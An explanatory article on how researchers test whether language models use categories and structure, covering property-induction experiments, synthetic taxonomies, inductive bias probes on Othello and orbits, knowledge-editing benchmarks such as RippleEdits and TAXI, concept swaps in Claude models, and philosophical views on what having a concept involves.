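| Model | Sensitivity, text-based pairs | Sensitivity, judgement-based pairs | Correlation with text-based similarity | Correlation with judged similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
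| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The models also preferred "no" for 83% to 98% of questions that asked about a different property from the one given, such as whether robins "have feps" given that birds are daxable, so they were not responding to the two nouns alone.

The correlations are hard to interpret because the members in these sets are, on average, more similar to the general category than the non-members are. If members were exactly as similar to the category as the similar non-members, and a model ignored similarity and output "yes" for every member and "no" for everything else, its outputs would still correlate with similarity at about 0.43. All the text-based correlations are below this baseline. The judgement-based ones are above it, but the baseline would be higher if members were more similar to the category than the similar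 non-members are.

Comparisons within each group are better evidence. Among both members and non-members, the models on average gave "yes" a higher probability for similar items than for dissimilar ones. But membership usually had the larger effect. The average was mostly above 0.5 even for dissimilar members, and seldom above 0.5 even for similar non-members. The exception was Llama 3 8B on the judgement-based pairs.

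### Graded answers in people and models

In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman reported that people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. A model that is less sure about penguins is therefore behaving like people. However, Sloman concluded that people might be computing similarity instead of consulting a stored taxonomy. If he was right, matching people on this task is weak evidence that a model uses the link between "penguin" and "bird".

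Whether the gradation is a mistake depends on what the premise means. If "birds are daxable" means that every bird is, penguins must be daxable too. But it could also be a generalization like "birds fly", and a penguin could easily be an exception. Rodriguez and colleagues' prompt allows both readings. Adding "all" would remove the ambiguity, and any remaining difference between robins and penguins would then be an error.

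Similar non-members are more informative, because neither reading of the premise implies anything about bees. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Sloman's experiments did not include such pairs, so they cannot show whether people also extend properties from a category to things outside it. The researchers suggest that membership may determine whether people extend a property at all, while similarity affects how strongly they extend it. The average answers of most of the models fit this pattern.

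Another drawback of invented properties is that nobody can tell what kind of property "daxable" is. Rodriguez and colleagues note that a biological property, such as having an ulnar artery, is likely to be common to bears and whales because both are mammals. Studying food before attacking is more likely to be common to tigers and eagles because both are predators. Someone who understands these animals would therefore extend the two kinds of property to different animals. A researcher could test for this by stating the kind of property and inventing only the name, for example by calling "daxin" an enzyme in one question and a hunting technique in another.

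### Swapping part of an activation

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation that determines the answer, using distributed alignment search (DAS). The method works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes how the model computes its answer. Here, the proposal is that the model determines whether B is a kind of A, checks that the two properties match, and answers "yes" if both conditions hold.
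2. The researcher picks two questions that differ in the step of interest. The "base" question might ask about birds and orchids (correct answer "no"), and the "source" question about birds and robins ("yes").
3. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations **b** and **s** at the same layer and word position.
4. The researcher replaces the part of **b** that lies along certain directions with the corresponding part of **s**, then lets the remaining layers run.
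5. Training adjusts the directions until the swap changes the answers as the proposal predicts, as often as possible. The researcher then tests them on new pairs of questions.

For a single direction **u** of length 1, the altered activation is

**b**′ = **b** + [(**s** − **b**)·**u**]**u**.

If **b** = (1, 0), **s** = (0, 2) and **u** = (0.6, 0.8), the bracket is 1 and **b**′ = (1.6, 0.8). The dot product of **b**′ with **u** is 1.6, the same as for **s**, and the part of **b**′ perpendicular to **u** is the same as in **b**. In practice the method swaps many directions at once.

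The score is the share of new swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. The best scores were between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the model and the similarity measure. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the swap worked well at the last token of the specific noun ("robins"), in the middle layers. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same procedure to make the models answer "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". This worked less well, so the method was not simply learning to force whatever output it was trained to produce.

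To test whether the directions carried only taxonomy, the researchers applied them to just the hard cases, dissimilar members and similar non-members. The scores fell from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85 on the text-based pairs, and from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67 on the judgement-based pairs. They conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the same subspace of the models.

The drop may partly have a simpler cause, which is that the models sometimes misclassify B. On the full mix of pairs, the swap was about as accurate as the models' own answers (0.85 for both in Gemma 2 9B on the judgement-based pairs), as would be expected if the swapped part carried the model's own classification of whether B is a kind of A. If the model wrongly classifies bees as birds, swapping in that classification will produce the wrong answer and count as a failure, even though the method has found the right place.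 The result therefore seems good evidence that similarity has already influenced the classification by this point, but it doesn't show how the two combine in earlier layers.

Reversing the questions gives some evidence that the models' verdicts depend on more than similarity. "Birds" and "robins" are equally similar in either order, but a property of robins need not hold for all birds. When the researchers reversed the nouns, the models changed from "yes" to "no" for 24% to 49% of the members. These figures aren't necessarily poor, since people also generalise from robins to birds. The researchers then took swaps that had changed "no" to "yes" and repeated them with the nouns in reverse order. At the specific noun's former position, the swaps still worked in only 6% to 16% of cases for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 71% to 77% for Gemma 2 2B. In the first two models, the directions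 therefore depend on which concept is more general. The difference between models may not be very robust, because a different prompt reduced the figures for Gemma 2 2B to 22% and 27%.

### Eight invented things in a tree

The models in that study had already learned about birds from text that nobody could fully inspect, and that text could have connected robins and birds in any number of ways. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing the things as well as the properties, and by tracking how property induction developed as the models learned.

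They arranged eight invented entities in a three-level tree. All eight share two properties. The tree splits them into two groups of four, and the members of each group share two more properties. Each group then splits into two pairs, and the members of each pair share another two. Two entities therefore have six properties in common if they are in the same pair, four if they are only in the same group, and two otherwise. The training sentences give only the properties, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and never mention the groups.

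One entity also has a "probe" property, which the training sentences never attribute to the other member of its pair, the target. Each of the six entities outside the pair has its own control property. If the model uses the groups, it should give the target a higher probability of having the probe property than of having the control properties.

The researchers used two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published saved versions from different stages of training. They resumed training from one of these versions on the original kind of text. For 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in each batch contained sentences about the invented entities, which made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. They then measured

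*A* = log *p*(*P* | *E*) − (1/6) Σᵢ log *p*(*C*ᵢ | *E*),

where *E* is the target, *P* the probe property and *C*ᵢ the six control properties, and averaged the result over 12 sentence templates, ten of which had not occurred in training. They call this the induction advantage. If the log-probability of the probe property is −4.0 and the average for the controls is −5.2, the advantage is 1.2. The probe property is then about e^1.2, or 3.3, times as likely as a typical control.

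Both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B assigned the highest log-probability to facts they were trained on, a lower one to the target's probe property, and the lowest to the control properties. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from training but kept the probe and control facts, the difference between the probe and control properties disappeared. This is strong evidence that the models had learned which entities belong together from their shared properties.

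However, the experiment can't distinguish use of a category from use of similarity, because the members of a pair are also the entities with the most properties in common. The tree has no case like a penguin that belongs to the "bird" group but has more in common with a fish. The induction advantage is also an average over all six controls, so it does not show whether a property spreads further within a group of four than outside it.

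#### Recovering the tree from the activations

Sobotka and colleagues took each entity's activation from a middle or later layer of the network. They paired the entities so that the total cosine distance was as small as possible, then paired the pairs in the same way. This did not recover the tree before the extra training. Afterwards it recovered the tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in Pythia 160M. The method always produces a balanced tree, so only the placement of entities in it is evidence, and only one of the 105 × 3 = 315 possible arrangements is correct. The average similarity between entities also rose with the number of levels they shared, as Saxe's theory of simplified networks predicts.

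When the invented sentences stopped after 5,000 steps, both the memorised facts and the induction advantage decayed within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. In another experiment, the researchers regrouped the same entities into a second tree. The models gradually lost the first grouping, but learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first.

#### Weaker induction in larger models

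Models with more ordinary training before the invented facts generally showed more induction. With the same invented data, the induction advantage tended to shrink as model size increased from Pythia 70M to Pythia 2.8B, and it was smaller in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, while a small one has to save capacity by representing what the entities have in common. In support of this, they found that larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller induction advantage early in the extra training.

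The weaker induction might also be a reasonable response to the data. In every batch, the target appears with all six properties it shares with the other member of its pair, but never with the probe property. After thousands of batches, a good learner could conclude that the probe property belongs to only one entity. People in induction experiments usually get no such evidence, because they learn the new fact once. The models of different sizes also kept their original learning rates, so size may not be the only cause. Sobotka and colleagues note that developers normally increase data along with model size, and that larger models may need more exposure before they form shared categories.

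In a further experiment, the researchers avoided the problem of repeated evidence by training Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B only on the shared properties and introducing the probe and control properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions of these sentences, both models favoured the probe property for the target. They had therefore learned a grouping from one set of facts and applied it to new ones, much as people do when they hear something new about robins. When the prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, the models gradually shifted to following the prompt as it included more examples.

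### New labels for the same board

Property induction can be extended to structures other than trees of kinds. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a general version, called an inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in some ways and not others. One of their cases was the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a copy of the model further on 100 labelled sequences, and checked which labels it gave to other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

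If the model represents a game by its board, it should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board, whichever random labels it has learned. The first score measures how consistently it does this. A model that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect first score, so the second score measures how well the model distinguishes sequences that reach different boards. Both scores run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

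A transformer trained to predict Othello moves chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. A transformer without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84. On the second measure, the trained model was worse at separating boards that allow the same legal moves (0.46) than other pairs of boards (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that it represents enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not necessarily the whole board. This resembles a classifier that groups animals only as finely as its labels require.

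However, the scores may not measure what they seem to. The untrained transformer had better scores than the trained one but was less accurate at judging which player has more pieces (75% against 96%). Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores do better on three such tasks, but they give the correlations without signs. Calculated from the published results, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so models with better scores tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly affects these figures, but the relation is also negative among the five trained models alone.

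### Predicting orbits without using forces

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, which it did almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further on the forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

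They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

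That comparison favours the simpler method, because a planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass. The transformer received only positions, so it could not work out the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by adding two true force values from each test orbit to the training data, so that the transformer only had to account for distance. They also found poor results when the two bodies had comparable masses, so the missing masses are probably not the whole explanation.

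In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the positions in five solar systems, with 10 of the 450 force values for each, and asked to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so this partly tested whether the models would recognise them. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure largely to how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the coordinates from the trained vectors, with an *R*² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit formed a blurred cloud in this representation.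 A model that can't represent position accurately will also have trouble with distance, and therefore with force.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using the coordinates directly as numbers and adding noise to make the predictions more stable. What the models represented then depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | *R*² for forces | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
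|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the model seemed to fit an ellipse and continue it, in line with the astronomer Johannes Kepler's description of orbits. Kepler's description is a coherent account of planetary motion, and over many steps this model predicted more accurately than the two-position model. A researcher who tests only for Newton's quantities could therefore conclude that the model lacks structure when it has learned a different structure. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the researcher to specify the structure in advance.

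The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δ*t*, and for a planet of mass 1, the next position is approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **F**Δ*t*²,

where **r**ₜ is the current position and **F** is the force. The first two terms are simple arithmetic on the input, so computing the force is nearly all that remains for the model to learn. Training the two-position model on a new task that depends on force, as Vafa and colleagues did with theirs, would test whether it can use the force that the probes found.

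## Changing what the network holds and checking what follows

A researcher can change a stored fact or an active concept directly, rather than giving the network new facts in words through training sentences or prompts, and then check which other answers change. Suppose a network uses the category "fish" to work out that a trout has gills. If the researcher changes the category to "bird", the answer about gills should change too, but the answer about the capital of France should not. If the network stores the fact that trout have gills separately, as in the earlier penguin example, the category may be the only answer that changes.

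### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing methods change a language model's weights so that it completes one statement differently. Rank-one model editing (ROME), a method from 2022, treats the weight matrix **W** of one layer as a kind of lookup table. The input vector **k** stands for the subject, such as "trout", and the output **Wk** carries information about it. A simplified version of the edit is

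**W**′ = **W** + (**v**\* − **Wk**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**·**k**),

where **v**\* is the output the researcher wants. Multiplying **W**′ by **k** gives **v**\*, as intended. For any other input **m**, the output changes by (**v**\* − **Wk**)(**k**·**m**)/(**k**·**k**), which is 0 if **m** is perpendicular to **k**. The edit therefore acts mainly on text that mentions trout.

The result depends on **v**\*, which ROME finds mainly by searching for a vector that makes the new word likely after the edited statement. A vector that makes "bird" likely after "A trout is a kind of" may represent the concept of a bird, or it may do little more than raise the word's probability.

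### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests what follows from such edits. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, uses facts from the public database Wikidata and contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. One edit falsely makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

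The researchers compared ROME with MEMIT, which extends it to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to convert a new fact into a change of weights. These are the results for GPT-2, averaged over the three sets of edits:

| What the question tests | Example | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
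| A second step after the new fact | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| A step before the new fact | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| A fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Two other kinds of question test whether the edit carries over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", and whether the network still lists his real siblings. Accuracy on the questions using other names was at least 86.8% in every setting.

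Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that relied on facts the model had known beforehand. GPT-2 had answered the questions in the bottom row correctly before the edit, but afterwards it got about six in ten of them wrong. The edits therefore did a lot of damage, as well as failing to spread to related facts.

Across all the models, average accuracy for the editing methods was between 38% and 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and by 29 points on LLaMA 7B.

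Some of the failures seem to come from how the edit works. "Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling?" does not mention Prince, so ROME's change to the "Prince" input is unlikely to affect the answer. GPT-2 may well connect "A is B's sibling" with "B is A's sibling" in other circumstances.

It is also not always clear what should follow from a change. The researchers give Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same when he gains a new sibling, but one of their rules derives a person's mother from the sibling's mother. Someone who learned that Prince had an unknown brother might reasonably wonder about the parents.

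### Changing what kind of thing something is

Categories make the expected consequences clearer. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, wrote 976 edits by hand, each of which moves a familiar thing to a new category, such as a Siamese from "cat" to "dog". The edit never mentions the properties. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions about them, such as what sound a Siamese makes, with "meow" among the wrong answers. They tested Llama-2 7B with ROME, with fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) and with the new fact in the prompt:

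| Correct answers (%) | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that both categories share | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The unedited model usually picks the original property, so it scores below this on properties that should change. Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly, but the model inferred hardly any of the properties that follow from it.

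ROME's 43% includes the 22% of edits that failed. If the properties stayed at the unedited rate of 14% after those edits, the rate for successful edits would be (43 − 0.22 × 14)/0.78, or about 51%. This is well above guessing, so at least some of the properties in Llama-2 7B seem to depend on the category.

The comparison probably overstates the gap between people and the model. The people were told that a thing inherits the properties of its new category, with the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales. The model was asked only to imagine the new category. Without such an instruction, a person could reasonably conclude that some dogs meow. People who learn that whales are mammals and not fish don't conclude that whales have legs. A reclassification can change what we believe about the category as well as the thing, so links without exceptions make the fairest test.

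The bottom row is also a weaker test of side effects than it seems. Cats and dogs both have fur, so the answer "fur" is correct whether or not the edit worked. Facts about other animals or unrelated subjects would better test whether the damage seen in RippleEdits also occurs here.

Powell and colleagues also reversed the questions. After "One type of cow is a", the model edited with ROME produced the newly assigned animal 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 5% of the time. The simplified formula predicts this, because the subject has not yet appeared when the model has to answer. The prompt method scored 100%, but the researchers suspect the model was just repeating a name it had recently read.

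#### Results from 2026

Editing a fact in a model's weights still does not reliably update the facts that follow from it. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used rules extracted from a database of facts to determine what each edit implies. With ROME and fine-tuning, they found a performance gap of up to 24% between the edited facts and the implied ones. Both are older methods, so newer ones may do better. Researchers also still use the RippleEdits questions to test other kinds of editing. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) steers a model's activations and scores the result on four of the six RippleEdits criteria.

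Comparisons between such scores can be misleading, because counting only successful edits means each method is tested on different facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports scores based on 18 to 99 of 100 edits, depending on the condition. Among the edits that worked in both conditions, accuracy on logical consequences was identical, but there were only eight or nine of these edits.

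Similar tests now exist for pictures. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects the name a model gives to something in a photograph, such as a musical instrument. It then checks whether the model can recall, without the photograph, what the instrument looks like, and whether it can answer encyclopaedic questions about the instrument in the picture. A model that has only attached a new name to a photograph should fail both checks.

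### Facts that change together without a logical link

Even when a consequence does change, the reason may have nothing to do with inference. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked at which weights two facts depend on. For a question *q* with answer *a*, the gradient ∇*P*(*a*|*q*) records how much the answer's probability would change if each weight changed slightly. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity of two facts' gradients:

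GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*a*ₓ|*q*ₓ), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ|*q*ᵧ)).

A short calculation shows why this should matter. Suppose an edit moves the weights a small step η along the gradient for fact *x*. The probability of fact *y* then changes by approximately

Δ*P*ᵧ ≈ η ∇*P*ₓ·∇*P*ᵧ = η ‖∇*P*ₓ‖ ‖∇*P*ᵧ‖ GradSim(*x*, *y*).

With only two weights, let the gradient for *x* be (3, 4) and η be 0.01. The edit raises the probability of *x* by 0.25. It raises a fact with gradient (4, 3) by 0.24 and leaves one with gradient (4, −3) where it was. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the facts mean. (ROME does not take exactly this kind of step, so for ROME the argument is only suggestive.)

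Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, and found that GradSim correlated with how well an edit spread (as high as 0.85). After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also wrongly completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, and the probabilities of the two statements rose almost together. When asked which language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again instead of "Arabic". The edit's gradient was more similar to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for "Arabic". When the researchers edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about it in the other language, the gradients were nearly perpendicular and the new fact seldom carried over.

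If editing a model to say "a trout is a bird" also makes "a trout has feathers" more likely, the model may have inferred the second statement from the first. The apparent link may also arise only because the two sentences share weights, since they have similar wording and often occur in similar texts.

The evidence for the rival explanation is only a correlation. The data fall into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and the difference between them may account for much of the correlation. The researchers also found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. If shared weights explained every change, one would expect them to predict the unwanted changes too.

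Both explanations can be true at once. A network that infers that something has feathers from the fact that it is a bird uses the same weights for both facts, so their gradients should be similar. To separate inference from overlap, a researcher could pair each consequence with a statement that doesn't follow but has the same GradSim, such as "a trout is not a bird" or "a trout is a bird feeder". If the consequences change more than the statements they are paired with, overlap alone can't explain the difference.

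### Replacing a concept during a single run

Researchers can replace a concept while the model processes one prompt, without changing its weights. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

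To find out, the researchers built a copy of the model in which 30 million sparse features, similar to those of an SAE, replaced some of the parts, and traced which features affected which. They grouped the relevant features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then tested the groups in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas".

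They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, the model answered "Sacramento". The edit introduced a state and the model answered with its capital, so the model must have applied "capital of" to that state.

Lindsey and colleagues present this as a case study and describe their published examples as a biased sample. They estimate that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this figure does not measure how often swaps worked. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. They also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas, so the model used both inference and something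 like a memorised answer.

#### How often the swaps work

A larger study from Anthropic in 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports success rates. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it estimates the direction in a layer that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. To swap concept *s* for concept *t*, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix **V**, find how much of each the activation **h** contains, and exchange the amounts:

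**h**′ = **h** + **V**(σ(**c**) − **c**), with **c** = **V**⁺**h**,

where **V**⁺ is the pseudoinverse of **V** and σ exchanges the two entries of **c**. If **h** is (3, 1, 5) and the two directions are the first two axes, **h**′ is (1, 3, 5). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

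The "spider" direction might partly encode the answer "8", in which case the swap would insert a "6" directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers at different depths. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

A single swap can also change the answers to several related questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the network's answers to separate prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so there was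 little to exchange.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model clearly connects Spanish with Spanish words, but continuing the passage in Spanish did not depend on the direction the researchers had changed.

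### A scorecard for one edit

After changing a network's category for trout from fish to bird, a researcher can score the result by checking ten facts that are true of birds but were false of trout: they have feathers, wings, a beak, two legs, lungs and warm blood, lay hard-shelled eggs, have young called chicks, belong to the class Aves and descend from dinosaurs. The researcher should also check ten facts that should stay the same, including some that use the same word (Schubert wrote the "Trout" Quintet), some about similar animals (salmon have gills) and some about unrelated subjects (Paris is the capital of France). "Trout live in rivers" is best left out because it is unclear whether it should change.

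A sham edit, which alters the network by the same amount in a random direction, shows how much would change anyway. The results might look like this:

| | Before | After the edit | After the sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category given for trout | Fish | Bird | Fish |
| Consequences: answer fits a bird | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Consequences: old answer remains | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
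| Consequences: some other answer | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unrelated facts still correct | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The real edit changed five more consequences correctly than the sham edit did, and both did the same damage to unrelated facts. This suggests that the size of the change caused the damage, while its content caused the additional correct consequences. A single combined score would hide this. The real edit would get 14 out of 20, but an edit that did nothing would get 10, and so would one that changed all ten consequences correctly and ruined every unrelated fact.

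Ten facts are also too few to give a precise estimate. Even if the results were independent, 6 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. They are not independent, because one poor edit could spoil all ten. The researcher should therefore repeat the test on many things and categories.

### A missing link or a crude edit

The four consequences that failed to change correctly are hard to interpret. The network may not connect "bird" with lungs, for example, or the edit may have changed the word without changing the concept. The edit may also have disrupted something that later layers use.

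If the edit were clean and the link missing, the model should still give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each combination of three models and two methods, and in each combination the model gave the old answer in at most 32% of them. The other responses were incorrect or unrelated text, or replies such as "unknown". Most of these failures therefore look more like disruption than a missing link, although the words "Imagine that" in the prompt may have encouraged some of the "unknown" replies.

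A network can keep giving its old answer even if the link exists, because it may also have stored that answer separately. "A trout has gills" is a common enough fact that the network could still give it after the trout's category changes, just as a network can get from Dallas to Austin without using Texas as a step. TAXI and RippleEdits provide some evidence of this. In TAXI, ROME changed the properties of rare examples slightly more often than those of typical ones (45% against 40%). In RippleEdits, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for random subjects in the model GPT-J, but only 5.5% for popular ones. Little-known animals are therefore better subjects for the test than trout.

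Trying a second kind of edit on the same model is one of the most useful controls. The fine-tuning results alone would suggest that Llama-2 7B barely links categories to properties, but the model got about twice as many of the same properties right when it was edited with ROME or given the prompt. It therefore had links that fine-tuning had failed to engage. A crude edit is a less likely explanation for the prompt's score of 47%, because the prompt doesn't change the weights. The model may have lacked some of the links, or it may have been poor at following an unlikely supposition.

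Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, swapped concepts in five models answering two-step questions. Several were Mamba models, which carry a running memory from word to word. The swaps produced the requested answer in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials, compared with 47 of 90 for the larger Qwen3.6-27B in their earlier work. In most failures, the model kept its original answer. A stronger edit often made the model output the new concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of Newton's first name.

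On one of these models, Mamba-3, the forceful edit succeeded in 16 of 90 trials when the researchers changed only the running memory, and in none when they also changed the activations passed between layers. Both versions used the same model and questions, so missing links can't explain why the second version failed. In a related test on the same model, a swap in the memory succeeded in 19 of 90 trials and a random change of matching size succeeded in 1, so the successes didn't come just from disturbing the model.

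Their results also show why a researcher should first check which questions the unedited model can answer. Before any swap, the five models answered only 19 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly. A model that can't name the language of Brazil when asked normally will not name it after a swap either. Wang and Reid note that even a correct original answer doesn't establish that the model can answer correctly for the replacement, so the researcher should test the unedited model on both.

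If a network answers a question in several steps, changing only the result of the first step may leave the old result of the second in place. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed vision-language models a flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. Replacing both the country and the capital produced the intended answer more often than replacing the country alone. Some failures of the single replacement therefore had a cause other than a missing link between the capital and its division.

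The best evidence for a missing link would be a single edit that changes most of the consequences but consistently fails to change one. If the edited network attributes feathers, wings and a beak to a trout but never lungs, the edit has evidently introduced more than the word "bird". The researcher would still need to confirm that the network attributes lungs to ordinary birds, and that this depends on the category rather than on a separate fact about each species. The answer about lungs might also depend on a part of the activation that the edit did not reach, as the Spanish continuation did. Copying the whole activation from a prompt about a real bird, and then progressively smaller parts of it, would show which part the answer depends on.

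## What a pass or a failure shows about understanding

Even if a network passed all the tests described so far, including the one that changes trout from fish to bird, philosophers would disagree about whether it had the concept of a trout, because they disagree about what having a concept involves.

### Whether causal links are enough

According to inferentialism, a concept gets its content from its role in inference. Gábor Forrai (2009), in *Brandom and Two Problems of Conceptual Role Semantics*, compares two versions of this view. In one, conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block and others proposed in the 1980s, the role is a place in a web of causes and depends on how an individual is actually disposed to infer. The web also includes perception and action. Seeing a dog can cause the thought that a dog is nearby, and the thought that it is about to bite can cause someone to jump. Interventions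 on a neural network measure causal roles of this kind fairly directly. On this view, a network that passed the tests would have at least part of the concept.

In Brandom's version, the role consists of the commitments and entitlements introduced earlier, so it concerns what a speaker ought to infer. These commitments and entitlements come from social practice, because members of a community treat a speaker as committed to further claims and sanction anyone who does not behave accordingly. Forrai explains that Brandom defines the role by what speakers ought to infer mainly because an account of concepts has to distinguish correct from incorrect uses.

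The classifiers that labelled bird feeders "hummingbird" made no mistake if their concept is defined only by what they tend to apply the label to, because the concept would then be "hummingbird or feeder". To call the label wrong, we need a standard for correct use that doesn't come from those tendencies.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz review two possible sources for such a standard. The first is the function a state acquires in training. Training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution does, so a state could acquire the function of representing hummingbirds, and activating it for anything else would be an error. But training also rewarded the classifiers for responding to feeders, so selection alone may not determine which function the state has. The second source is assessment by people, who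 know that the label was meant for birds. By their assessment, responding to a feeder is an error, but this condition is so easy to meet that even a thermostat does, since people say it is wrong when it misreads the temperature of a room.

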